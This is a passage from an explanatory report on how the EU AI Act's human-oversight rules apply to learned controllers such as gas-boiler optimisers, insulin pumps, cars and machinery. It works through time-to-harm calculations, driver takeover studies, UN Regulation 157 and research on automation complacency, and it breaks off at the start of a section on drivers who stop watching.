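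They also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The exclusion therefore does not exempt every controller, even though every controller automates something.

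The provider decides what a system is for but does not control what happens when it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore use manuals and sales material as evidence of a system's purpose, and its architecture and failure modes as evidence of danger. They count drift and timing errors as malfunctions, as well as wrong outputs, so a steering command that is correct but arrives 200 milliseconds late could make a controller a safety component.

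The Commission published these draft guidelines in May 2026, before the new definition became law, and they are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless regards them as a strong indication of the approach national authorities will follow.

### A boiler optimiser, classified

One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system's classification depends on its design. Burning a cubic metre of methane completely takes about 9.5 cubic metres of air. In a hypothetical case, a conventional boiler supplies 12 to be safe and loses heat by warming the surplus, while a learned optimiser saves gas by reducing the supply to 10.

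If the oxygen sensor drifts and reads too high, the optimiser cuts the air to 9 cubic metres, about 5% too little, and the flame begins to produce carbon monoxide. Because this failure can poison the household, Article 6(1b) makes the optimiser a safety component. Its maker therefore cannot rely on Article 6(1a), even though the optimiser's purpose is efficiency and it has no safety function. EU law on gas appliances requires an independent body to examine the boiler's design, which meets the other condition for being high-risk. The optimiser is therefore high-risk, and Article 14 applies to it from 2 August 2028.

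Suppose the maker adds a conventional burner control that keeps the air between 11 and 14 cubic metres, whatever the optimiser's command, and shuts off the gas if the flame fails. The optimiser's worst command can then only waste fuel. The European Commission asks whether the product "is designed in a way that" a failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or explosion, and this one apparently is not. The maker has probably avoided Article 14 by installing a safeguard that engineers can inspect, which is good for the household.

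It is less clear how reliable the safeguard has to be. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger, but it sets no probability threshold. If the burner control relied on the same drifting oxygen sensor as the optimiser, a single fault could make both fail, and the argument for exemption would no longer hold.

The law is also unclear about damage to property. The definition of a safety component mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimiser that could crack the heat exchanger without hurting anyone fits the definition, but its maker could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and that no other provision reverses the exclusion.

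According to the Commission, an optimiser that only plans heating times around the household's habits falls outside the definition if its failure would cause no more than discomfort or a higher bill.

### Pumps, cars, aircraft and utilities

Annex I of the Act lists, in two sections, the product laws these rules are tied to. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A. For products covered by Section B, lawmakers left most requirements to each sector's own rules.

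| Learned controller that is a safety component | Place in the AI Act | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Household gas boiler | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Warehouse robot or forklift | Annex I, Section B since July 2026 | No, but machinery law must reflect it by 2 August 2028 |
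| Car | Annex I, Section B | No, future vehicle rules must take it into account |
| Aircraft | Annex I, Section B | No, future aviation rules must take it into account |

Medical devices remain in Section A. EU law puts closed-loop systems such as automated insulin pumps in its highest risk class, which always requires assessment by an independent body, so a learned dosing controller will be high-risk. Under the amendment, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply as well. Those parts could include Article 14.

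According to the European Commission, lane assistance that a carmaker offers as a convenience is still a safety component if a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. But vehicle law is in Section B, so this classification does not make Article 14 apply. The European Union's lawmakers expect the sector rules to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

Aviation follows the same pattern. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out a paragraph that the amendment inserted into seven articles of the civil aviation regulation. The paragraph requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components under those articles. The aviation authorities keep their own procedures for approval and enforcement.

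Annex III, which lists sensitive uses rather than products, covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. A recital describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. By this description, a learned monitor that watches the pressure in a heating network is covered, but a learned controller that runs the pumps may not be. However, Article 6(1b), which takes precedence over a recital, suggests that the controller is covered if its failure could hurt someone.

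According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft says that a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III, whether or not a person takes part in its operation. A distillation column that makes chemicals for sale supplies none of the services listed in Annex III, so its controller could count as high-risk only by another route, such as the law on pressure equipment.

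### Machinery moves to its own law

Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the amendment moved it to Section B. Lawmakers reasoned that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) together might create overlaps, and that machinery was specific enough to justify its own rules. To keep protection at a consistent level, they required the Commission to add the relevant high-risk requirements, including those of Article 14, to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

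Trade unions objected to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and the driver stops the truck just in time. Afterwards there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, and fear that the replacement rules will be late or diluted.

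They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicated paperwork. The Commission's draft guidelines support this argument by describing a single compliance framework that avoids "any possible duplication". This weakens the lawmakers' main reason for the move.

The claim that the move leaves a temporary gap is weaker. The high-risk rules had not yet started to apply to machinery and, after the postponement, would not have applied before August 2028. If the delegated acts arrive on time and in full, a forklift driver will be protected no later than a patient with an insulin pump. The risk is that the acts, which are still to come, will be late or incomplete.

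The delegated acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 26 is not on the list, and it does not apply directly to products in Section B. A warehouse that runs forklifts with learned controllers will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer with real authority. General workplace law still requires employers to provide suitable equipment and training, but that duty is less specific.

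Ståhl and Romani write that the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's rules on data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. But its rules on supervision are in some ways more exact than Article 14 of the AI Act. They provide for a supervisor who watches autonomous mobile machinery remotely, though not necessarily all the time.

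The machine must give this supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, and raise an alert when a present or imminent danger requires intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

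This requirement amounts to a switch with an alarm, and it suits a fast controller because nobody has to judge individual commands. But it covers only mobile machines, so a robot arm bolted to the floor falls outside it, even if its controller is learned. For control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation also requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. Makers may dispute whether a network with fixed weights is self-evolving.

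Until the Machinery Regulation has standards of its own, a machine that meets the AI Act's standards will be presumed to satisfy the regulation's AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They are right, and very few of the AI Act's standards are available yet. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026. The European Parliament's briefing, updated two days later, lists the rest as still in development.

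### The draft standard on human oversight

One of the unfinished standards is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to the British listing, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

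Its table of contents covers several problems that fast controllers raise, with risk management headings for "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict". The drafters evidently expect some systems to be too fast for a person to correct in the moment, which counts against the strictest reading of Article 14. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness mentioned in the article. The intervention functions are disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state.

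The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. In Baum and Laux's terms, the first two can be real-time oversight and the last is after-the-fact oversight. Oversight in advance has no category of its own, although it is often the only kind that can affect a single 20-millisecond command. The draft also has a clause on limits to residual risk where the deployer carries out the measures, which matters to any maker who plans to rely on an operator staying alert.

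The German comment period closed on 7 October 2026. The next step could be quick because, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the European standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to let drafts in this programme skip the formal final vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Until the standard is finished and the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, following it gives a maker no presumption of compliance with Article 14.

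International guidance on human oversight of AI systems is also being drafted. The comment period for the draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), ended in February 2026. Because it is guidance, a maker could use it to design human oversight but could not rely on it alone to show compliance with European law.

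## Whether a person can act in time

The draft European standard allows for systems that are too fast for a person to correct. To know which failures are too fast, a maker has to compare the time available to correct each failure with the time the machine and the person together need to correct it.

### Time to harm

Time to harm is the time from the start of a failure to the last moment at which the harm can still be prevented. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its perception network loses track of a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead. If nobody brakes, the car hits the lorry after 6.7 seconds. The time to harm is shorter because the car needs distance to stop. On a dry road, slowing at 8 m/s², it needs 56 metres, so the brakes must be fully on by the time it is 56 metres from the lorry, which gives a time to harm of 4.8 seconds. On a wet road, slowing at 5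 m/s², it needs 90 metres, and the time to harm drops to 3.7 seconds.

Safety engineers already have two similar terms. In IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, "process safety time" is the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the protective function does not act. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, uses "fault-tolerant time interval" for the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

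Both end at the hazardous event, but time to harm usually ends sooner because the remedy takes time to work. If a reactor bursts ten minutes after its cooling fails, and emergency cooling needs seven minutes to bring the temperature down, the process safety time is ten minutes but the time to harm is three. An engineer who copied the ten minutes into the operators' instructions would overstate the time they have to act by more than a factor of three.

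### The condition for real-time oversight

A person can oversee a failure in real time only if

t(detect) + t(alert) + t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(recover) < time to harm

The machine carries out the detecting and alerting stages, and the person carries out the rest. The times below are invented, but the four stages from "notice" to "act" total 2.7 seconds, close to the average that experiments with drivers have found.

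| Stage | In the lorry example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor finds that camera and radar disagree | 0.33 |
| Alert | The car sounds a warning | 0.10 |
| Notice | The driver looks up | 0.5 |
| Understand | The driver sees the lorry and realises the car is not slowing | 1.0 |
| Decide | The driver chooses to brake, not swerve | 0.5 |
| Act | The driver's foot reaches the brake | 0.7 |
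| Recover | The driver presses harder until the car brakes fully | 0.8 |

The total is 3.9 seconds, which leaves 0.9 seconds to spare on a dry road. On a wet road the driver is too late.

"Recover" here means the time from first touching a control to fully applying the right correction. It excludes the time the car then takes to stop, because the time to harm already allows for that. The stages can overlap, in which case their sum overstates the time needed. For example, a driver may move a foot towards the brake while still working out what is wrong. A driver who is watching the road may also spot the lorry without any alert.

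### Delays inside the device and on the network

Most of the 0.33 seconds for detection is spent waiting for frames. The loop in this example runs every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor raises the alarm only after camera and radar disagree in five consecutive frames. If the fault begins just after the camera has taken a frame, the fifth bad frame arrives up to 250 milliseconds later. Jitter, the variation in cycle timing, might lengthen each of those cycles by 5 milliseconds, adding 25 milliseconds. The network then needs up to 40 milliseconds to process the last frame and the monitor another 10 to check it, for a total of 325 milliseconds.

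The 40 milliseconds must be the worst-case time for inference (one run of the network). The average might be 20, but a run takes longer when another program is using the same memory or when the chip gets hot and slows down. A maker who measures inference time on a cool test bench with nothing else running will get a lower figure than the car's actual inference time on a summer afternoon.

Sounding the alarm after two bad frames would save 150 milliseconds but cause more false warnings. Doubling the chip's speed would save 20 milliseconds out of 3.9 seconds, which would hardly matter to a driver.

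A network link matters more. If the overseer sits in a control room, the video might take 0.2 seconds to reach the screen and the command another 0.1 seconds to get back. The car travels 9 metres in that time, and the driver's margin would shrink from 0.9 seconds to 0.6, even with a good connection. A mobile link that usually takes 0.3 seconds can stall for two or three seconds, so a maker who relies on a remote overseer has to include the longest plausible stall in the calculation, or have the machine respond by itself when the link stops carrying data.

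### How quickly drivers respond

Most of the evidence on the human stages comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which drivers had to take control from a car that was steering and controlling its speed. The studies' 520 mean takeover times, from 4,556 participants, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

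That figure is the time from the request, or from the event on the road, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It doesn't measure whether the response was right. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

The longest mean takeover time, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Across the studies, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. Within studies that compared a short time budget (the time the system gives the driver) with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how fast drivers think they need to be, so the 19.79-second mean does not show that those drivers were incapable of responding in three seconds.

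Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, which would turn the 0.9-second margin in the lorry example into a shortfall of 0.5 seconds. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they took over in the same experiment, so a participant who has just practised is probably quicker than an owner who hasn't had to take over for months.

Averages also don't show how slow the slowest people are. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual times could be much longer than the means they had pooled, and that collisions are the outliers. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watch the system until it asked them to resume control, with no danger ahead. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, according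 to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The drivers with a newspaper were slower and varied more.

A time budget twice as long as the average driver needs can still be too short for the slowest drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment with a budget of seven seconds. In dense traffic, young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average to touch a control, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common assumption for skewed data like these, a rough calculation suggests that about one driver in a hundred would need 7.1 seconds or more, which exceeds the budget.

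Drivers in real cars can be faster. The same review cites 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

### From the first touch to regained control

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) records both a driver's first conscious input after a takeover request and the moment when the driver has finished braking or changing lanes. The 57 participants sat in a simulator at 100 km/h and did a memory task until the car asked them to take over, seven seconds before it would reach a collision blocking the lane. Each participant did this nine times, with different traffic and different memory tasks. Denser traffic led to harder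 braking and smaller margins, although drivers always had the same seven seconds.

Safety and comfort were best when five to six seconds remained after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues call this time the takeover buffer and recommend that designers add one to the driver's predicted takeover time. However, the time budget in the experiment was always seven seconds, so a driver had a 5.5-second buffer only by responding within 1.5 seconds. The result may show that quick drivers do well, but it is weaker evidence that a slow driver would do equally well with a longer budget.

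On real roads, the danger can grow after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, and the assistance switches off at the midpoint. The cars were fitted with openpilot, an open-source driving-assistance system, but in about two-thirds of the clips the factory's own system was driving and openpilot only recorded. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers that led to a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light, which left 6,206 for analysis.

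In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The usual measure of danger here is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The median conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

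These are not reaction times, because there was no common takeover request to measure from. The assistance was Level 2, so the driver was supposed to be watching. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

A narrowing margin also does not prove that the driver was late. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is four seconds. The driver takes over and immediately brakes at a steady 2 m/s². By Wang and Zhou's equation, time to collision rises only once the braking exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which is 2.5 m/s² at the start. The time to collision therefore keeps falling for 1.1 seconds, to 3.9 seconds, before it recovers. The driver braked without delay and was never close to a crash, since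 the gap never drops below 15 metres, but would still count among the 78.5%.

Some real cases left much less time. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. The data cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. They do show that the driver is only beginning to recover when the log reads "driver in control", so a manufacturer that stops timing there leaves out a second or two that the driver still needs.

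### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum takeover period for cars that keep their lane by themselves. The regulation covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" to the driver. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds and keep driving in the meantime, though it may slow down. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. If the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then slows at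 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres to stop, so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the event.

The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for an unresponsive driver before it starts to stop. A driver may have less time than that before a danger. When a load falls off a truck three seconds ahead, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the load, but it must also brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, the car may start to stop immediately. The regulation meets the time condition mainly by not relying on the driver for anything urgent.

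Ten seconds is longer than nearly all the mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected from studies, but it would have been too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. The regulation tries to exclude the worst cases by requiring the car to check the driver. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds.

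For driver assistance, UN Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, leaves responsibility with the driver, who must therefore be ready at all times. For fully automated driving, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulation in June 2026. Under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, so the regulation could take effect at the end of January 2027.

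Liang and colleagues' review argues that giving drivers thirty seconds to take over would make takeovers worse, even if ten seconds is too short for some. In the experiments it covers, recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The review proposes that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then decline. A driver who gets a request long before the reason for it is visible may take it for a false alarm and go back to watching a film.

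The review sketched the inverted U without fitting it to data. The curve's outcome measure includes comfort and traffic flow as well as safety, and the review predicts that safety will stay high past the peak. One study it cites even found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The evidence supports the claim that extra time eventually stops helping, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it causes crashes.

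### A robot that falls and a pump that drifts

No comparable body of experiments exists for the other machines, but physics and physiology set limits of their own.

If the balancing robot, an inverted pendulum, starts from rest at a lean of θ₀ and its controller stops correcting, the lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t√(g/l))

where g is 9.81 m/s² and l, the height of the robot's weight, is one metre. From 1 degree, the lean reaches 2.5 degrees after half a second, 11.5 degrees after one second and 30 degrees after 1.3 seconds. The formula is exact only for small angles, but the full equation gives nearly the same time.

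The robot barely leans in the first half-second. An overseer who responded after 0.69 seconds, the fastest mean in the driving studies, would find it leaning by 4.4 degrees and would still have to correct it. If the overseer took 2.72 seconds, the robot would already be on the floor. Even 30 degrees is a generous limit, because if the robot's legs can catch it only up to 10 degrees, the time to harm is less than a second.

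A plain stop button would make things worse, as with the exoskeleton. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned robots, gives the same warning about robots carrying a load.

Many people can balance a broomstick on a fingertip, and a stick 1.5 metres long topples at about the same rate as the robot, so people can be fast enough for this kind of task. They do this by watching the stick and moving their hand continuously. An overseer standing beside a robot that has walked perfectly for an hour is not already making corrections, and would have to start only once the robot began to fall.

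The insulin pump appears to be the easy case, since an error takes an hour or more to do harm. Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. a pump begins to deliver too much insulin. At 2:15 the insulin takes effect, and the sleeping wearer's glucose starts to fall from 130 mg/dL at 1 mg/dL a minute. At 3:31 it reaches 54, which clinicians regard as seriously low. Sugar takes about 15 minutes to work, so the wearer has to swallow some by 3:16. The time to harm, counted from 2:15, is 76 minutes, and the pump issues about 15 commands in that time.

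If the low-glucose alarm is set to 70 mg/dL, it sounds at 3:15. By then, 75 of the 76 minutes have passed, and the wearer has one minute to wake up, understand the alarm and find something sweet. Sensor readings also lag several minutes behind blood glucose, so even that minute is probably gone. An alarm set to 90 mg/dL would sound at 2:55 and leave 21 minutes, but it would also go off on many nights when nothing was wrong.

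An awake wearer who looked at the trend at 2:40 could easily have dealt with the problem. A person can catch a pump failure in the afternoon but sleep through the same failure of the same pump at night, even though harm takes just as long to develop.

### Is real-time oversight of fast loops impossible?

A common argument holds that people cannot oversee fast controllers in real time at all. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

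1. To oversee a controller in real time, a person must be able to stop each harmful command before it takes effect.
2. Even someone waiting for a signal with a finger on the button needs about 0.2 seconds to respond to it.
3. A fast loop computes a command and carries it out in 50 milliseconds or less.
4. So the person cannot stop the command.
5. Therefore real-time oversight of fast loops is impossible.

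The second and third premises are safe to accept, and the fourth step follows from them. A machine could signal some actions in advance, as a car does before changing lanes, but it cannot do that for every steering correction.

The first premise is the weak one, because a single command rarely does the harm. In the lorry example, the car issues 96 commands before the crash becomes unavoidable, and the driver can miss the first 78 and still stop in time. The person has to act within the time to harm. With that correction, the conclusion is that real-time oversight is impossible for any failure whose time to harm is shorter than the seven stages combined. This version is sound, but it no longer involves the loop period, and it applies to cases such as the falling robot and the lorry on a wet road rather than to every fast loop.

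Someone who wants to keep a person in charge of the robot can still object that warning signs often come before a failure. A robot may stumble more often before it falls, or a motor may run hot. A person who notices such signs may have minutes to act before the failure.

Wang and Zhou's data give this objection some support. They measured how fast each gap was closing relative to its length, and compared that rate with the one a model of human braking would have produced from the same position. The more the assisted car's rate exceeded the model's, the more likely the assistance was to switch off in the next quarter of a second. Drivers seem to step in when the car is not slowing as a person would, although this measure only slightly improved the prediction of when they did. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on the video but missing, late or wrong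 in the car's recorded data. This is a good reason to have a person there, since they could see the vehicle through the windscreen.

This objection holds only if the sign comes early enough for a person to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an early mistake in a long task may become apparent only after the robot has touched something or has few ways left to recover. A learned controller in an unfamiliar scene may also go from normal behaviour to a wrong command within one cycle.

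The sign must also be specific enough to act on. Suppose a robot falls ten times in 1,000 hours of walking, and eight of the falls follow a wobble that begins 30 seconds earlier, which gives an operator plenty of time to have the robot sit down. But the robot also wobbles twice an hour for harmless reasons. An operator who acted on every wobble would interrupt the robot 2,008 times to prevent eight falls, or 251 times per fall, and would probably stop responding long before that. If engineers found a sign that preceded the same eight falls with only 20 false alarms, the operator would interrupt the robot 28 times, which is a reasonable job for a person. The other two falls come without a wobble, and for those the operator still has only 1.3 seconds.

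## Awareness, trust and overreliance

The time-to-harm calculation assigns a fixed number of seconds to noticing a problem and another to understanding it, but both take longer for someone who has watched a controller work perfectly for months. A participant in a driving simulator knows that something will happen soon, while an operator at ENEOS Materials may go a whole season without having to correct the distillation column. By then the operator may look at the display less often, know less about what the column is doing and be out of practice at running it.

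### Seven terms that people mix up

| Term | Meaning | Example at the column |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next | The operator sees steam use rising, suspects deposits in the heater and expects the valve to reach its limit by morning |
| Vigilance | Sustained attention to a display on which little happens | The operator still spots a small pressure change in the sixth hour |
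| Mode confusion | Believing that the machine is in a different operating mode from the one it is in | The operator thinks the controller is running the steam valve, but a colleague has switched it to manual |
| Trust | The expectation that the controller will help when the outcome is uncertain and matters | The operator expects the controller to cope with a new raw material |
| Reliance | Leaving a task to the controller | The operator lets it run the valve |
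| Complacency | Checking less than the risk warrants because the controller has been reliable | The operator looks at the trend once an hour instead of every ten minutes |
| Automation bias | Giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves | The software reports a pure product, and the operator dismisses a laboratory sample that disagrees |

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so an operator can rely on a controller they distrust. An operator with three columns to run, for example, may leave one to such a controller for lack of time. Overreliance is the behaviour of depending on a controller more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Complacency and automation bias can both lead to it. Poor vigilance is a different problem, since even an operator who deeply distrusts a controller will eventually stop noticing a dull display.

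Lost vigilance, misplaced trust and mode confusion also need different remedies. A rest break restores vigilance but does not correct misplaced trust, and a clear label on the screen can resolve mode confusion without making the work less boring.

Mode confusion can quickly do a lot of damage. Slides by SA Technologies, the consultancy of the engineer Mica Endsley, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 145 knots is only about 850 feet per minute.

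### How a reliable controller weakens its own backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation makes human operators a poor backup. The paper is an argument about process plants and reports no original experiment. It begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which often include emergencies.

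The decline starts when operators get less practice. Suppose operators who ran a column by hand adjusted its valves 30 times a shift, and the learned controller that took over needs help four times a year. If five crews share the work, each crew has to help less than once a year on average.

Operators' sense of when and how much to adjust a process deteriorates without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner. When the process starts to oscillate, that operator also has trouble telling whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a valve adjustment. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

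Operators also look at the display less over time. Bainbridge concludes from the vigilance studies of the time that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If a fault is visible for 20 minutes before it does harm, an operator who checks every ten minutes will always see it in time, but one who has drifted to checking once an hour will see it in only a third of cases. A common remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

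The controller can also hide the fault. Suppose deposits build up in the heater at the base of the column. Over a week, the controller opens the steam valve from 50% to its 70% limit, and the temperature stays exactly on target. The temperature starts to fall only when the valve reaches its limit, so the first obvious symptom appears when the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore says automatic systems should monitor the process for unusual movements as well as keep it on target.

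An operator who takes over starts with an incomplete picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on the little they can see. In the example above, the whole fault lasts only 20 minutes.

Bainbridge argues that monitoring a computer's decisions is an "impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, so the operator has no better standard for judging it. This is too strong as a general rule, since checking a result is often easier than producing it. An operator who could never have found the best valve settings can still read a purity measurement. But the measurement comes after the decision, so it lets the operator judge the past hour's work, not the command the controller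 is issuing now. Judging the current command is even harder with a learned controller, which has no written rules that the operator could follow step by step.

Bainbridge also worried that the first generation of automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators. The same may be true of the column at ENEOS Materials. Anyone hired there since the controller became permanent may never have set its valves by hand. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Neither prepares them for a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general problem-solving. The most reliable systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the largest training budget.

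### What the experiments measured

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. The five levels of control ranged from deciding alone to leaving everything to the program. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. Poorer situation awareness went with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a change from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information.

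In 2014, a team led from the Technical University of Berlin combined this experiment with 17 others. Each had compared at least two degrees of automation. The team divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a system does more of one stage or takes on a later one. For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated the rank correlation, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

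| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance when the automation failed. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result for situation awareness narrowly met it. Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits this pattern strongly, with values of −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. It found no difference in workload, so participants lost track of the task without finding it easier.

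The risk of a poor recovery seemed to rise with each step up in automation, but the team found bad consequences most likely when automation goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A learned controller is well past the line because it both chooses the action and carries it out. However, four of the six experiments have no figure for performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 appears to come from only the other two, both run by members of the same Berlin team. The result is plausible but deserves less weight than its size suggests.

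Some experiments suggest the opposite. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a test of 30 people on a task that changed as they worked. By the Berlin team's coding, situation awareness improved with the degree of automation (+0.60), and recovery from failures hardly depended on it (+0.03). Losing track of the process is therefore a common but probably avoidable effect of automation.

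None of these experiments tests Bainbridge's claim about skill very well. Most of the participants were students who learned the task for the experiment and had little skill to lose. An operator's skill fades over years, and a laboratory session can't reproduce that.

### Drivers who stop watching

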